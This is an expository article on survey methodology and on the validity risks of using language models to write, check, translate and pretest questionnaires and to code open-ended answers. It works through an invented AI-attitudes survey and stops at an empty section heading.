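# AI tools in designing and analysing surveys: risks to validity and the need for disclosure

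## How surveys produce estimates and where AI enters

Surveys estimate what a population thinks, does or knows by questioning a sample of its members. In the last few years, researchers have used language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written instructions, for parts of this work. The models draft questions, sort written answers into categories, summarise results and, most controversially, generate answers that no person gave. Any of these uses can cause a survey to measure something other than what the researchers report, and readers often have no way to notice.

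In an invented example, researchers survey 1,000 adults to find out whether the public supports regulating AI and what people fear from it. They ask several closed questions about regulation, each with a fixed list of answers, and one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", which people answer in their own words. They then sort the open answers into categories such as job loss, false information and loss of human control, which survey researchers call "coding". The headline result is that 31% of adults worry most about job loss.

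### From a construct to a percentage

Survey methodologists have a standard list of the ways a figure like that 31% can differ from the true value, which they call total survey error. Hansen, Benson and colleagues (2016), in *Survey Quality*, divide the list into representation, which concerns whether the people who answered can stand in for the whole population, and measurement, which concerns whether their answers capture what the researchers wanted to know.

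Survey design begins with a construct, the thing that a question should measure, such as support for regulating AI companies. Researchers turn the construct into an item, which is one question together with its answer options. If they write "Should the government protect children from harmful chatbots?", many people who oppose regulation in general will still answer yes. In *The Cornerstones of Survey Research*, de Leeuw, Hox and Dillman use the term specification error for an item that measures a different concept from the intended one. A larger sample does not correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

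Next the researchers recruit respondents. If they recruit online, they miss adults without internet access, which causes coverage error. Because they question 1,000 people rather than everyone, the result will also vary by chance, which is called sampling error. For a simple random sample, the standard error of 31% among 1,000 people is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

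Some people decline to take part or skip questions, and if they differ from those who answer, the survey has nonresponse error. Open questions suffer most from skipping. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* puts the average skip rate on the organisation's online US panel at about 18% for open questions, against 1% to 2% for closed ones. At that rate about 180 of the 1,000 adults would leave the worry question blank. If they are mostly people with no particular worry, the remaining answers overstate public alarm. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that all 1,000 answered.)

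When people then answer, the form of the question can produce measurement error. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% when it was on a list of five options, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. In the open version, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% in the closed version. Results like these are a good reason to keep an open question in the AI survey. However, people answering open questions tend to repeat ideas from the questions just before, so placing a closed question about automation and employment ahead of the worry question would probably increase the job-loss figure.

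Coding introduces processing error. The researchers write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for assigning answers to them, and someone applies it. An answer such as "scared it will take over everything at my work" could go under job loss or loss of control, and two careful people may disagree. Three researchers at Pew Research Center made a similar kind of judgement when they classified 92 survey questions, rather than answers, by features such as how much thought an answer required. Even with written rules, all three agreed only about half the time, though at least two agreed in more than 90% of cases.

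The last step is weighting. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, the researchers count each of them twice. This works only as far as the young people who answered resemble those who did not. Where the two groups differ, the result is adjustment error.

All these errors take one of two forms. Variance is random scatter that would differ if the researchers ran the survey again, and bias is systematic error in one direction. Hansen and colleagues combine them in the usual way, as the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose faulty coding adds 4 points to the job-loss figure. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the mean squared error is 1.5² + 4², or about 18, and its square root, the typical error, is 4.3 points. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 halves the standard error but only reduces the typical error to about 4.1 points.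 The published margin of error, about 3 points, also halves, so the survey looks twice as accurate.

The textbook *Total Survey Error in Practice* warns that margins of error are too small whenever they leave out major sources of error. Most surveys leave them out because designing a survey to estimate each component of error separately is a heavy burden, as Groves and Lyberg (2010) observe in *Total survey error*. AI matters here because the errors it adds are mostly in the components that nobody estimates.

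### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and supports the conclusions that researchers draw from it. Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A measure can be reliable without being valid.

A survey item can be reliable and still partly measure something other than the opinion it asks about. Suppose 70% of respondents agree that "The government should regulate AI companies more strictly", and 70% agree again when the researchers repeat the survey a month later. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a habit that is more common among less educated and less informed respondents, according to Pew Research Center. If 50% of a second random sample agree with the opposite statement, that the government should leave AI companies alone, at least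 a fifth of the public would have to agree with both. The item gives consistent results, but part of what it measures is the habit of agreeing. It is also a poor basis for comparing graduates with everyone else, since the habit is stronger in one group than in the other. Asking respondents to choose between the two statements works better.

Coding can go wrong in the same way. A language model may consistently file answers containing the word "robots" under job loss, even when the answer is about something else. Getting identical codes from two runs is some evidence that the coding is reliable, but a person has to read some of the answers to check whether it is valid.

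### What matters about language models

To code the worry question with a language model, a researcher writes instructions called a prompt, which usually contains the codebook and one respondent's answer. The model returns the name of a category, and the researcher repeats the process for all 1,000 answers.

Small changes to the prompt can change the results, much as small changes to a survey question do. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reworded a labelling prompt several times without changing its meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the result 8 to 28 percentage points from the other versions, and turning verbs into nouns moved it 16.5 points from the original. Swapping in synonyms moved it about 3 points, which could have been chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) describes the same instability and finds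 it worst in tasks that require interpretation. Taking a majority vote across several prompts only partly stabilised the labels.

Even with a fixed prompt, the output can vary from run to run. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then, in many common settings, draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives "job loss" a probability of 0.55 for the ambiguous answer above and "loss of control" 0.45, it may output either label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities themselves also shift slightly with the processor and the batch size, the number of requests that a machine handles together. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so a clear answer will tend to keep its label while a borderline one may not.

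Some models change their labels between runs more than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven open models, which researchers can download and run themselves, each labelled the same 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times. A text counted as unstable if its label changed even once. LLaMA 3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were the least stable, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much steadier. For some models, the unstable texts were also the ones on which human coders disagreed, so repeated runs of those models would be an easy way to find answers that a person should check. For other models, this link was weak.

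The third difficulty is that the model may change. Lerner, a methodologist at the survey organisation NORC, warned in *The Promise & Pitfalls of AI-Augmented Survey Research* (2024) that each update can alter a model's responses to the same prompt and data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that many commercial providers still do not fully document their updates. Suppose the researchers repeat the AI survey in the autumn with the same prompt, and the job-loss figure rises from 31% to 36%. The public may have grown more worried, or the provider may have changed the model between the two surveys. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of old answers and running them through the model again at intervals. If the codes for those answers shift, the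 model has changed. Running an open model on one's own computers also helps, because nobody else can update it.

### The roles that AI can take

In May 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US professional body whose ethics code sets disclosure standards, published a task force report called *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. It includes a checklist of what researchers should disclose about their use of AI. *More Parameters Than Populations*, a literature review by Eck (2025), groups uses of language models by whether they occur before, during or after data collection. Rothschild and colleagues group them by risk.

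| Role | What the AI does | In the example survey | Risk | Current prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Drafts, edits and translates questions | Suggests wordings for the worry question | Manageable | High |
| Briefer | Summarises results and answers queries about them | Writes the summary that carries the 31% | Manageable | Medium |
| Analyst | Transcribes, cleans, codes and models the data | Sorts the 1,000 open answers | High | High |
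| Data collection | Interviews people, or generates answers in their place | Asks a follow-up question, or answers as an imagined 45-year-old | High | Medium |
| Workflow | Runs several stages with little human view of the steps between | Takes the topic and returns a finished report | Very high | Low |

These ratings are coarse. Cleaning structured data falls under the high-risk analyst role, although the report describes it as low-risk. Interviewing and generating answers share one rating, although the report calls synthetic responses the riskiest of the core tasks. Synthetic responses also fit poorly with total survey error, a list that methodologists developed for human respondents.

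An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. In a randomised experiment with 1,200 participants by Barari and colleagues, cited by Rothschild and colleagues, such follow-ups drew more specific and detailed answers. However, they also make answers less comparable, because respondents no longer all get the same questions. This risk is fairly low when the system only switches between text and voice, but high when it may write new questions or change the wording.

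Respondents also use AI to polish open-ended answers or complete the whole questionnaire, but that is a separate problem from researchers' use of it.

The task force ranks the roles by whether a person can inspect what the AI produced. A draft questionnaire is short, so an expert can read and correct it before anyone answers it. Readers of the published survey can't go through 1,000 conversations with an AI interviewer or work out why it pressed one person and not another, so they have to rely on the researchers' account. Two years earlier, *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research* (Rothschild, Brand and colleagues, 2024) had used a related criterion, how much control the researcher gives up. By that criterion, asking a model to comment on a question is safer than asking it to write one, and letting it run the interview is riskier than either.

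Inspection is a sensible basis for a ranking, but people don't always check what they can. In a survey of this size, one person could read all 1,000 open answers and their codes in a day or two, so coding is easier to inspect than its rating suggests. But few may do so. The task force observes that researchers quickly adopted AI for processing data, with comparatively little scrutiny, while synthetic respondents met with suspicion from the start. Analysis is also the only role that rates high on both risk and prevalence, which makes it the most likely place for AI errors to reach published results today.

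Ease of inspection is also a poor guide to how much damage a missed error does. Researchers can correct a miscoded answer later if the original text has been kept. But a slanted question that a reviewer misses affects everyone who answers it, and the researchers cannot ask the same people afresh. The "manageable" rating for question writing therefore depends on reviewers catching the flaws in a model's drafts.

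## Survey questions written, edited or tested by a language model

Before a survey reaches any respondents, researchers can use a language model to draft its questions, edit them, translate them and even test them.

To draft questions, the researcher gives the model a definition of the construct, describes the population and the answer format, and asks for more items than the survey needs. Some systems add source material. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (Adhikari, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a research question, retrieves ten similar questions from a database of existing surveys, and summarises five recent news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then uses all of this to write the questionnaire. In early trials, extra context made the questions more specific but often less relevant to the research question.

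A researcher can paste draft questions into a language model and ask it to find faults, either in general or against a checklist. The model can also translate the questions and, if asked, list idioms and terms that have no close equivalent in the other language.

In an ordinary pretest, a few people from the target population answer the draft questions and tell an interviewer what they took each one to mean. Adhikari and colleagues use copies of a language model in place of both the respondents and the interviewer. Some copies answer as personas, which are invented people with a name, an age, a job and some opinions. Another copy acts as the interviewer and asks them how they arrived at their answers. A further copy reads the transcripts, lists the questions that caused problems and proposes new wording.

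Language models can draft survey questions with little effort, so a researcher can ask for fifty wordings and have an expert review the best three. Many of the drafts are also good, at least in form. In *AI for Survey Design*, Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026) had five models write questions about work, living conditions and politics using three kinds of prompt: a plain request for the item, a prompt that gave the model a role to play, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which had the model reason in steps first. Of 900 generated items, 612 were valid. The researchers scored them with the Survey Quality Predictor, a statistical tool that estimates how well an attitude question measures its concept from about 60 features of its form and language, such as the number of words and the labelling of the answer scale.

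Scores can theoretically run from 0 to 1, but in practice they range from 0.2 to 0.7 and average 0.58, according to the team's poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*. Chain-of-thought prompts produced the best items. GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the large open model LLaMA 3.1 70B reached similar quality, though LLaMA's items varied more. GPT-oss-20B and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B failed to produce valid results. Chain-of-thought items included an introductory text 90% of the time, compared with 12% for items from the plain request.

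However, a tool that scores a question's form doesn't measure whether the question is about the right thing. The earlier question about protecting children from harmful chatbots is short and clear, so it could score well despite its specification error.

### Faults to look for in a draft

A missing part of the construct is the hardest fault to spot, because every item on the page may look fine. Support for regulating AI could include support for safety tests, liability for harm, limits on police use and rules about personal data. A model asked for ten items may return ten versions of "The government should regulate AI companies more strictly". Someone who wants compulsory safety tests but no other new rules could not express that view.

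*Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance* (Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell, 2025) compared items that ChatGPT-4 wrote for three personality traits with established items written by people. For each trait, the two sets shared at least one dimension, but more dimensions appeared in only one set. The human items also had gaps, so the comparison is a reason to combine sources rather than avoid models. Four researchers reviewed the AI items and judged that about 20% did not relate to the intended trait at all, and that many of the rest were nearly identical to one another.

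Leading and double-barrelled wording is easier to see. "AI companies should be transparent about, and pay for, the serious harms their products cause" asks about two policies at once and assumes that the products cause serious harms. A model can introduce double-barrelled wording while correcting another fault. In the test by Adhikari and colleagues, the first draft of a political trust questionnaire included "The US Congress consistently demonstrates integrity in its decisions and actions". The simulated pretest marked "integrity" as vague, and the revised item became "The US Congress consistently upholds ethical standards and transparency in its decision-making process". The revised item asks about both ethics and transparency, so a respondent who thinks Congress is transparent but unethical can't answer it accurately.

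Models also have trouble writing reversed items, which scale designers include to cancel out some respondents' habit of agreeing with everything. In the study by Belwalkar and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 mostly wrote them by inserting "not", and reviewers found the results ineffective. For example, a supporter of regulation would have to disagree with the negative statement "The government should not regulate AI companies", which some people will get wrong.

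High reading level is another risk. "To what extent do you favour mandatory pre-deployment evaluation of advanced AI systems?" would confuse many people who could easily answer "Should AI companies have to test new products for safety before selling them?" Evidence is mixed on how often AI-written questions have this problem. Rothschild and colleagues cite experiments in which generated questions could be too hard to read for a general survey unless the prompt controlled the reading level. But in the study by Belwalkar and colleagues, the final AI-written scales needed a lower reading grade than the human-written ones. Reading level is simple to check with ordinary readability software, rather than a language model. Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Survey question evaluation at scale* that several models made systematic arithmetic errors when Olson and Buskirk asked them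 to calculate readability scores for 60 questions.

Difficult wording adds noise, and it also creates differential error, meaning error that is larger in one group than in another, because people with less education misread it more often. A difference in opinion that a survey finds between graduates and others may therefore be partly due to differences in comprehension.

A question can also make assumptions that don't fit the population being surveyed. "How worried are you that AI will replace you at the office?" makes little sense to a farm worker or a pensioner. Adhikari and colleagues tested whether a simulated pretest could find such problems. They took 30 American questions about climate change, replaced "United States" with "South Africa", and tested them on simulated South African personas. The system proposed changes to only five. Adhikari and colleagues asked 118 South Africans with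 university degrees in relevant subjects to rate the old and new versions from 1 to 5. Clarity rose from 3.87 to 3.97 and perceived bias fell from 2.58 to 2.51, but both differences were only marginally significant (p < 0.1). In side-by-side comparisons, participants preferred the new wording for four of the five questions.

These ratings show whether people liked the wording, not whether the questions still measure the same thing. Two of the revisions have little to do with South Africa and could change how people answer. One question, "How often do you discuss global warming with your friends and family?", became a question about "in-depth discussions", so someone who mentions the weather and the climate every week over dinner might move from "often" to "never". Another question asked respondents to assume that global warming is happening and to name its cause, but the original let them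 answer that it isn't happening. The model removed this option because it contradicts the premise, which left people who reject the premise with "Don't know" or "Other". The revised question is more logical, but its results would no longer be comparable with the American ones.

The last fault is loss of meaning in translation. Suppose the AI survey includes "I feel safe when I use AI", and a model translates it into German as "Ich fühle mich sicher, wenn ich KI benutze". The translation is fluent and matches the dictionary, but "sicher" can mean safe or self-assured, so some Germans will report how skilled they are with AI rather than how dangerous they think it is. Translating the German back into English may well produce "safe" again and hide the problem. If 60% of Americans and 75% of Germans agree with the statement, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects different opinions.

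Models can help find such ambiguities as well as create them. Rothschild and colleagues cite work by Metheney and Yehle in which ChatGPT usefully flagged ambiguous source wording, the wrong degree of formality and culture-specific concepts in translations into Castilian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that the language of the prompt changed the formality of the translation and could add unrequested cultural context. Quality also depended on the model and the language. The Chinese model DeepSeek did better than other models on Chinese items and worse on Korean ones. A team that uses one model to translate a survey into several languages therefore can't assume that the translations will be equally good.

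### Why paraphrases look reliable

Opinion researchers and psychologists often combine several items into a scale, because one item is a noisy measure. To judge whether the items give consistent answers, they usually report Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, the standardised version is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten varied items about AI regulation with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, which most researchers would accept. Ten paraphrases of "The government should regulate AI companies more strictly" might have an average correlation of 0.7, because anyone who agrees with one will agree with nearly all of them, and this would give an alpha of 7 / 7.3, or 0.96. The second scale looks better although it covers less of the construct.

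A scale with a higher alpha can be a worse measure of its construct. Suppose ten varied items correlate with one another at 0.3 only because each partly reflects a person's overall support for regulation. Each item then correlates at √0.3, or about 0.55, with that overall support. The sum of the ten items correlates with it at 10 × 0.55 / √(10 + 90r), where r is the correlation between items, which gives 0.90 when r is 0.3. If the items are replaced with ten paraphrases of one item, each may still correlate at 0.55 with overall support, but they also share everything peculiar to that item, such as how people feel about the word "strictly", and r rises to 0.7. Alpha then rises from 0.81 to 0.96, while the scale's correlation with overall support falls from 0.90 to 0.64.

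Human authors also write redundant scales, but models make this easier because they readily produce paraphrases. A researcher who picks the ten items with the highest correlations from a pool of a hundred will tend to pick the paraphrases. A simple precaution is to divide the construct into parts first and request a fixed number of items for each part.

### Generated scales given to people

Several teams have gone beyond inspecting generated items and put them to human respondents. The most developed method is AI-GENIE, which Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2025) present in *Generative Psychometrics via AI-GENIE*. It includes a direct remedy for the paraphrase problem. Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026), in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, set out the steps:

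1. A language model writes a large pool of items, or the researcher supplies one.
2. A second model turns each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A network analysis groups the items by similarity, and the software scores how well these groups match the ones that the researcher intended.
4. The software finds sets of redundant items and keeps only the most distinctive item from each.
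5. It compares the full embeddings with a reduced version and keeps whichever matches the intended groups better.
6. It repeats the grouping on 100 randomly varied copies of the data and drops items that keep changing groups.

AI-GENIE uses no human answers at any step, but its developers then tested items with people, in five nationally representative US samples with 4,964 respondents in total. According to *Generative Psychometrics via AI-GENIE*, the generated scales had structural validity comparable to that of scales written by experts, meaning that people's answers grouped the items about as well as they do for established scales. This is the largest human test of generated scales discussed here, and it is good evidence that a model can write items that belong together. It doesn't establish that the scales predict anything outside the questionnaire, such as behaviour. The method's main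 example, the Big Five personality traits, is also among the most heavily documented subjects in psychology. A model has much less text to draw on for AI anxiety, a newer construct, and for this the paper reports only a simulation.

Automated screening can itself remove items that a questionnaire needs. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, generated 32,000 Big Five items and passed them through a similar procedure with five embedding models. Each version produced a 40-item questionnaire for expert review. Across versions, the questionnaires had a median of 6 items in common. In some cases the grouping score improved even though the software had removed every item for one of the attributes that make up a trait. An expert who saw only the final 40 items would not know what the software had discarded. A researcher who relies on expert review should therefore show the experts the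 rejected items too, or at least a count of items for each part of the construct before and after screening.

*From Prompt to Practice*, a study in the journal *Survey Practice*, tested scales that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from one-line requests like those a novice might make. One scale measured self-esteem and the other, with 15 items, measured right-wing authoritarianism. The study gave both, unedited, to 140 undergraduates alongside established scales. The AI-written self-esteem scale correlated strongly with the standard one and gave a similar average. Both AI scales had higher internal consistency than the established scales. Agreement varied across the three parts of authoritarianism, with strong correlations for submission to authority and aggression but only a modest one for conventionalism.

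That is an impressive result for a one-line prompt, but the formula for alpha is a reason not to give the higher consistency much weight. The more consistent scale also left out some content, since three of the ten items in the established authoritarianism scale had no counterpart among the model's 15. Nor had the model worked from scratch, as its first authoritarianism item was almost a word-for-word copy of one in two earlier published scales. Researchers have been publishing items on self-esteem and authoritarianism for decades, so a scale for a new subject would be a harder test.

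Belwalkar and colleagues found more mixed results. They gave more than 250 human and AI items to 686 people with an average age of 24. After selection, the AI scales had reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.92, close to the 0.88 to 0.92 of the human scales, and participants could not tell which items came from a model. But demographic groups, including native and non-native English speakers, differed in how they answered a much larger proportion of the AI items than of the human items. Fewer than 50 participants were non-native speakers, so the language difference needs to be tested in a larger study. If it holds, AI-written items would distort group comparisons even when the scale looks as reliable as a human one.

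Asking a language model to revise its own scale may not improve it. Barends and de Vries (2025), in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had ChatGPT 4.0 write a 24-item personality inventory and then revise it to improve its consistency or coverage. According to Rothschild and colleagues, the revisions brought no significant improvement. All of these tests on people used models that are now old, and current ones probably write better first drafts.

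### Using a model to check questions

Researchers are also beginning to use language models to review draft questions. Roberts and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this for Survey Futures, a British research programme on survey methods. They used the QAS-99, a standard checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions about a question, such as whether it contains undefined technical terms, assumes knowledge that people may lack, or omits a possible answer.

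Master's students at the University of Lausanne drafted 118 questions and applied the checklist to them. One of the researchers, who has more than 20 years of experience in questionnaire design, then applied it to the same questions, as did GPT-4. On average, GPT-4 flagged 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1. The students may have been lenient because they were judging their own work, but they still flagged nearly twice as many problems as GPT-4.

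Roberts and colleagues then sorted the problems by the damage they can do, and counted how many of the problems the expert had flagged were also flagged by GPT-4 and the students.

| Risk from the problem | Expert's flags also raised by GPT-4 | Expert's flags also raised by students |
|---|---|---|
| People skip the question | 26% | 29% |
| Answers lean in one direction | 24% | 51% |
| The question measures the wrong thing | 15% | 34% |
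| Average, all types of risk | 22% | 37% |

GPT-4 did worst on the problems that matter most for validity. It often missed double-barrelled questions, missing answer options and questions that people may not know enough to answer. It was also poor at detecting questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another. For example, "Do you check facts that you get from a chatbot?" is easy to read, but many people who never check will say that they do. To spot this problem, a reviewer needs some sense of what respondents would be embarrassed to admit.

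Roberts and colleagues stress that the expert's flags can be wrong. The checklist encourages reviewers to flag too much, and experts differ. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts' averages ranged from 7.3 to 11.3 problems per question, and they agreed on only 72% of decisions. An earlier study by Metheney and Yehle, which used a shortened checklist, found the opposite pattern. Across 262 questions, GPT models raised problems that the single human expert had not in about 15% of cases and missed problems the expert had raised in about 5%. So the finding that models flag too little depends partly on the prompt and on how strict the human is.

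Results also depend on the model, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. In May 2026 the team gave the same prompt and the subset of 30 questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 6.1 problems per question, almost as many as the novices. For problems that push answers in one direction, it raised 62% of the expert's flags, compared with 21% for GPT-4, 42% for the novices and 67% for the other experts. This was a small test, with 30 questions and one run, but the two models differed widely on a type of problem that seemed to require human social experience.

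The expert had also flagged about three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4 flagged. A warning from the model therefore usually deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a question is sound. The model took less than a minute per question, while the expert took about 15 minutes, or roughly 30 hours for all 118. It makes sense to use the model to find the obvious faults first, so that the expert can spend the 15 minutes on whether the question measures the construct.

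Someone still has to judge the model's advice, since a novice might accept bad suggestions along with good ones. Olivos and Liu (2024), in *ChatGPTest*, gave GPT-4 a student's question about how often people spend time in parks and gardens, with the options "never", "1-2 days a week" and "3-4 days a week". The model correctly flagged the lack of an option for people who go every day. When the researchers added a sentence about the purpose of the study, it also wrongly flagged an overlap between the options. In another question it replaced "4 weeks" with "past month", which is vaguer because on the 20th some people will count back to the 1st and others to the 20th of the month before.

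### Testing AI-written questions on AI respondents

In a human pretest, respondents find faults that the author missed. A simulated pretest loses much of this benefit when the same model writes the questions and simulates the respondents, because the simulated respondents miss the same faults as the author. For example, if a model writes "pre-deployment evaluation" because the phrase is common in its training data, respondents simulated by that model will show no difficulty with the phrase, even when the model is prompted to answer as a 70-year-old who left school at 15.

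Suppose that a first check misses half of the faults in a questionnaire, and so does a second. A quarter of the faults survive both checks if the two are independent, but half survive if the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first. In that case, the second check makes the researcher more confident without finding any more faults. Switching to another company's model may not solve the problem. In the QAS-99 study, GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other on 83% of decisions, more than either agreed with the experts (69%) and more than the experts agreed among themselves. Some of that agreement arises because both models left most boxes unticked, but agreement between the models was still the highest after a correction for chance.

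Adhikari and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a simulated pretest helps. After the model had drafted a questionnaire on political trust, 50 simulated American personas answered it, and the reviewing model revised ten statements. The team then asked 238 Americans with relevant degrees to rate both versions. On the five-point scale, clarity fell from 3.16 to 2.86, while specificity rose slightly, from 2.86 to 3.00. A group of 13 experts also found the revised statements less clear, with ratings falling from 3.61 to 2.95, as well as less specific and more biased. Respondents found adapted items clearer only in South Africa, and only marginally, though Rothschild and colleagues cite the study as evidence that respondents in both South Africa and the United States found them clearer.

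One revision suggests that the reviewing model went wrong by treating a persona's doubt about Congress as a defect in the question. The draft asked whether respondents felt confident that Congress "will address the pressing issues of today". A persona called Ethan Clarke expressed uncertainty and a lack of confidence, which a human interviewer would probably have recorded as disagreement. The model instead proposed a statement that begins "I hold a cautious optimism". The revised item no longer works as a measure of trust, because people with no faith in Congress will disagree with it, and so may people with complete faith, who are not cautious. Models also tend to propose further changes each time they are asked, so the process has no natural end.

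Synthetic answers are also a poor basis for checking a scale's statistics, however well they match human opinion overall. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes model respondents that gave similar answers to similarly worded items even when the items belonged to different parts of a scale, which inflated the correlations between those parts. A researcher who calculated alpha from such answers could conclude that items measure the same construct when they merely use similar words.

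Methods that use no respondents at all, such as AI-GENIE's screening, avoid invented answers but cannot show whether people misinterpret a question. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) counts it as an advantage that AI-GENIE bypasses fatigue, misinterpretation and the wish to look good, which it classes as noise in human data. That may be fair in research on how concepts relate to each other, but finding misinterpretation is the main purpose of pretesting a questionnaire.

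Analysing wording alone is still informative. Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a language model to predict, from the text of survey items, how strongly people's answers to them would correlate. In a pilot, the predictions correlated at 0.71 with the real values for pairs of items and at 0.89 for the reliability of whole scales. With new items, the correlation for pairs fell to 0.59, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation. That is accurate enough to discard hopeless items before paying for respondents, but the remaining items still need to be tested on people.

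*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a limited use of simulation in developing a scale for people's trust in language models. The researchers first had GPT-4 answer the draft items as a set of simulated participants. One standard method found two underlying factors in the synthetic answers and another found three. The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 1,000 people.

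## How accurately language models code open-ended answers

When fieldwork for the AI survey ends, the researchers have 1,000 answers to "What worries you most about AI?" Some are easy to code, such as "losing my job to a computer". Answers such as "robots", "my kids" or "the people who own it" take more thought, and a few are just "???".

### The coding procedure

The researchers first write the codebook. They read answers and add categories until new answers stop requiring new ones. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, estimate that this takes at least a few hundred answers on a fairly complex topic. Each category then needs rules. The prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* use a helpful format, with separate rules for what belongs in a category, what does not, and how to decide tricky cases. For job loss, the rules might be:

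- **Yes:** The respondent fears that AI will replace workers, cut wages or make work harder to find.
- **No:** The respondent mentions robots or automation but not work.
- **Tricky:** "Scared it will take over everything at my work" counts as job loss, because the respondent is talking about their own workplace.

The codebook also needs a category for meaningful answers that fit nowhere else, and another for answers with no content, such as "???".

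Next, the researchers decide how much help to give the model. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the list of categories, with or without descriptions, but no coded answers. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes some answers with their correct codes. Fine-tuning trains the model on hundreds or thousands of answers that people have coded.

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, compared all these approaches. They sent each answer to the model separately, so that one answer could not affect the code for the next, and they shuffled the categories each time, because a model may favour an option for its place in the list.

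They also prompted the model to make its best guess in hard cases. Almost every answer then gets a code, but researchers can't tell which codes were guesses. Rothschild and colleagues suggest letting the model mark an answer for human review. "Robots" would be worth marking, since the respondent may be thinking of factory jobs or of killer machines. A person can then choose a category or record that the answer is too vague to code. Setting aside the hard answers raises the model's measured accuracy on the rest, so researchers should also report how many answers it marked for review.

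Finally, the researchers compare the model's codes with human ones. Hudde and Taflinger suggest hand-coding a random sample of about 200 answers. The person coding them should not see the model's codes, and the sample should exclude answers used as examples in the prompt.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and a model each code the same 200 answers, and researchers want to know how well the model recognises job loss.

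| | Model: job loss | Model: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: job loss | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Person: something else | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the two agree, 170 out of 200, or 85%. Precision is the share of the model's job-loss codes that are correct, 50 out of 70, or 71%. Recall is the share of the true job-loss answers that the model found, 50 out of 60, or 83%. Researchers often combine precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.77 here.

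Some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person used the job-loss code for 30% of answers and the model used it for 35%. If their coding were unrelated, both would use that code for 10.5% of answers (0.30 × 0.35) and neither would use it for 45.5% (0.70 × 0.65), so chance agreement is 56%. Observed agreement was 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

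Accuracy is most misleading for rare categories. If 2% of respondents worry about AI weapons, a model that never uses that code is 98% accurate on it, but its recall and kappa are both zero. Researchers with many categories therefore often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so that a rare category like weapons counts as much as a common one like job loss.

All of these measures except kappa treat the person's codes as the truth, and kappa is usually read that way too. This is a poor assumption when answers are ambiguous. Hudde and Taflinger asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or would not date a supporter of the other party. They developed 15 codes and agreed on the correct code for every answer through discussion. Two master's students then coded the same answers using two pages of instructions. The students' kappa was 0.65 and 0.66 against the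 researchers, but only 0.60 against each other. All three sets of codes matched on just 56% of answers.

One respondent, for example, did not care about political parties as long as a partner had common sense. The researchers coded this as a conditional yes, but a careful reader could also code it as a plain yes, since almost everyone wants a partner with common sense. If a model picks the second reading, its score falls even though its choice is defensible. It is therefore fairest to compare the model's score with that of a second person who codes the same answers independently.

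Even then, two people can share a misunderstanding, and a model that reproduces it will score well. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) instead describes having experts judge codes without knowing whether a person or a model assigned them. In the same study, four models each coded the same texts twice. The kappa between runs was 0.87 to 0.995, higher than between human coders, so most disagreements between people and models came from consistent differences in interpretation rather than chance.

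Agreement among several models cannot replace a human check either. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded 756 survey answers and chose identical codes for 59% of them. The researchers accepted those codes without further review, though they acknowledge that agreement establishes only the reliability of the coding.

### Two early tests with different results

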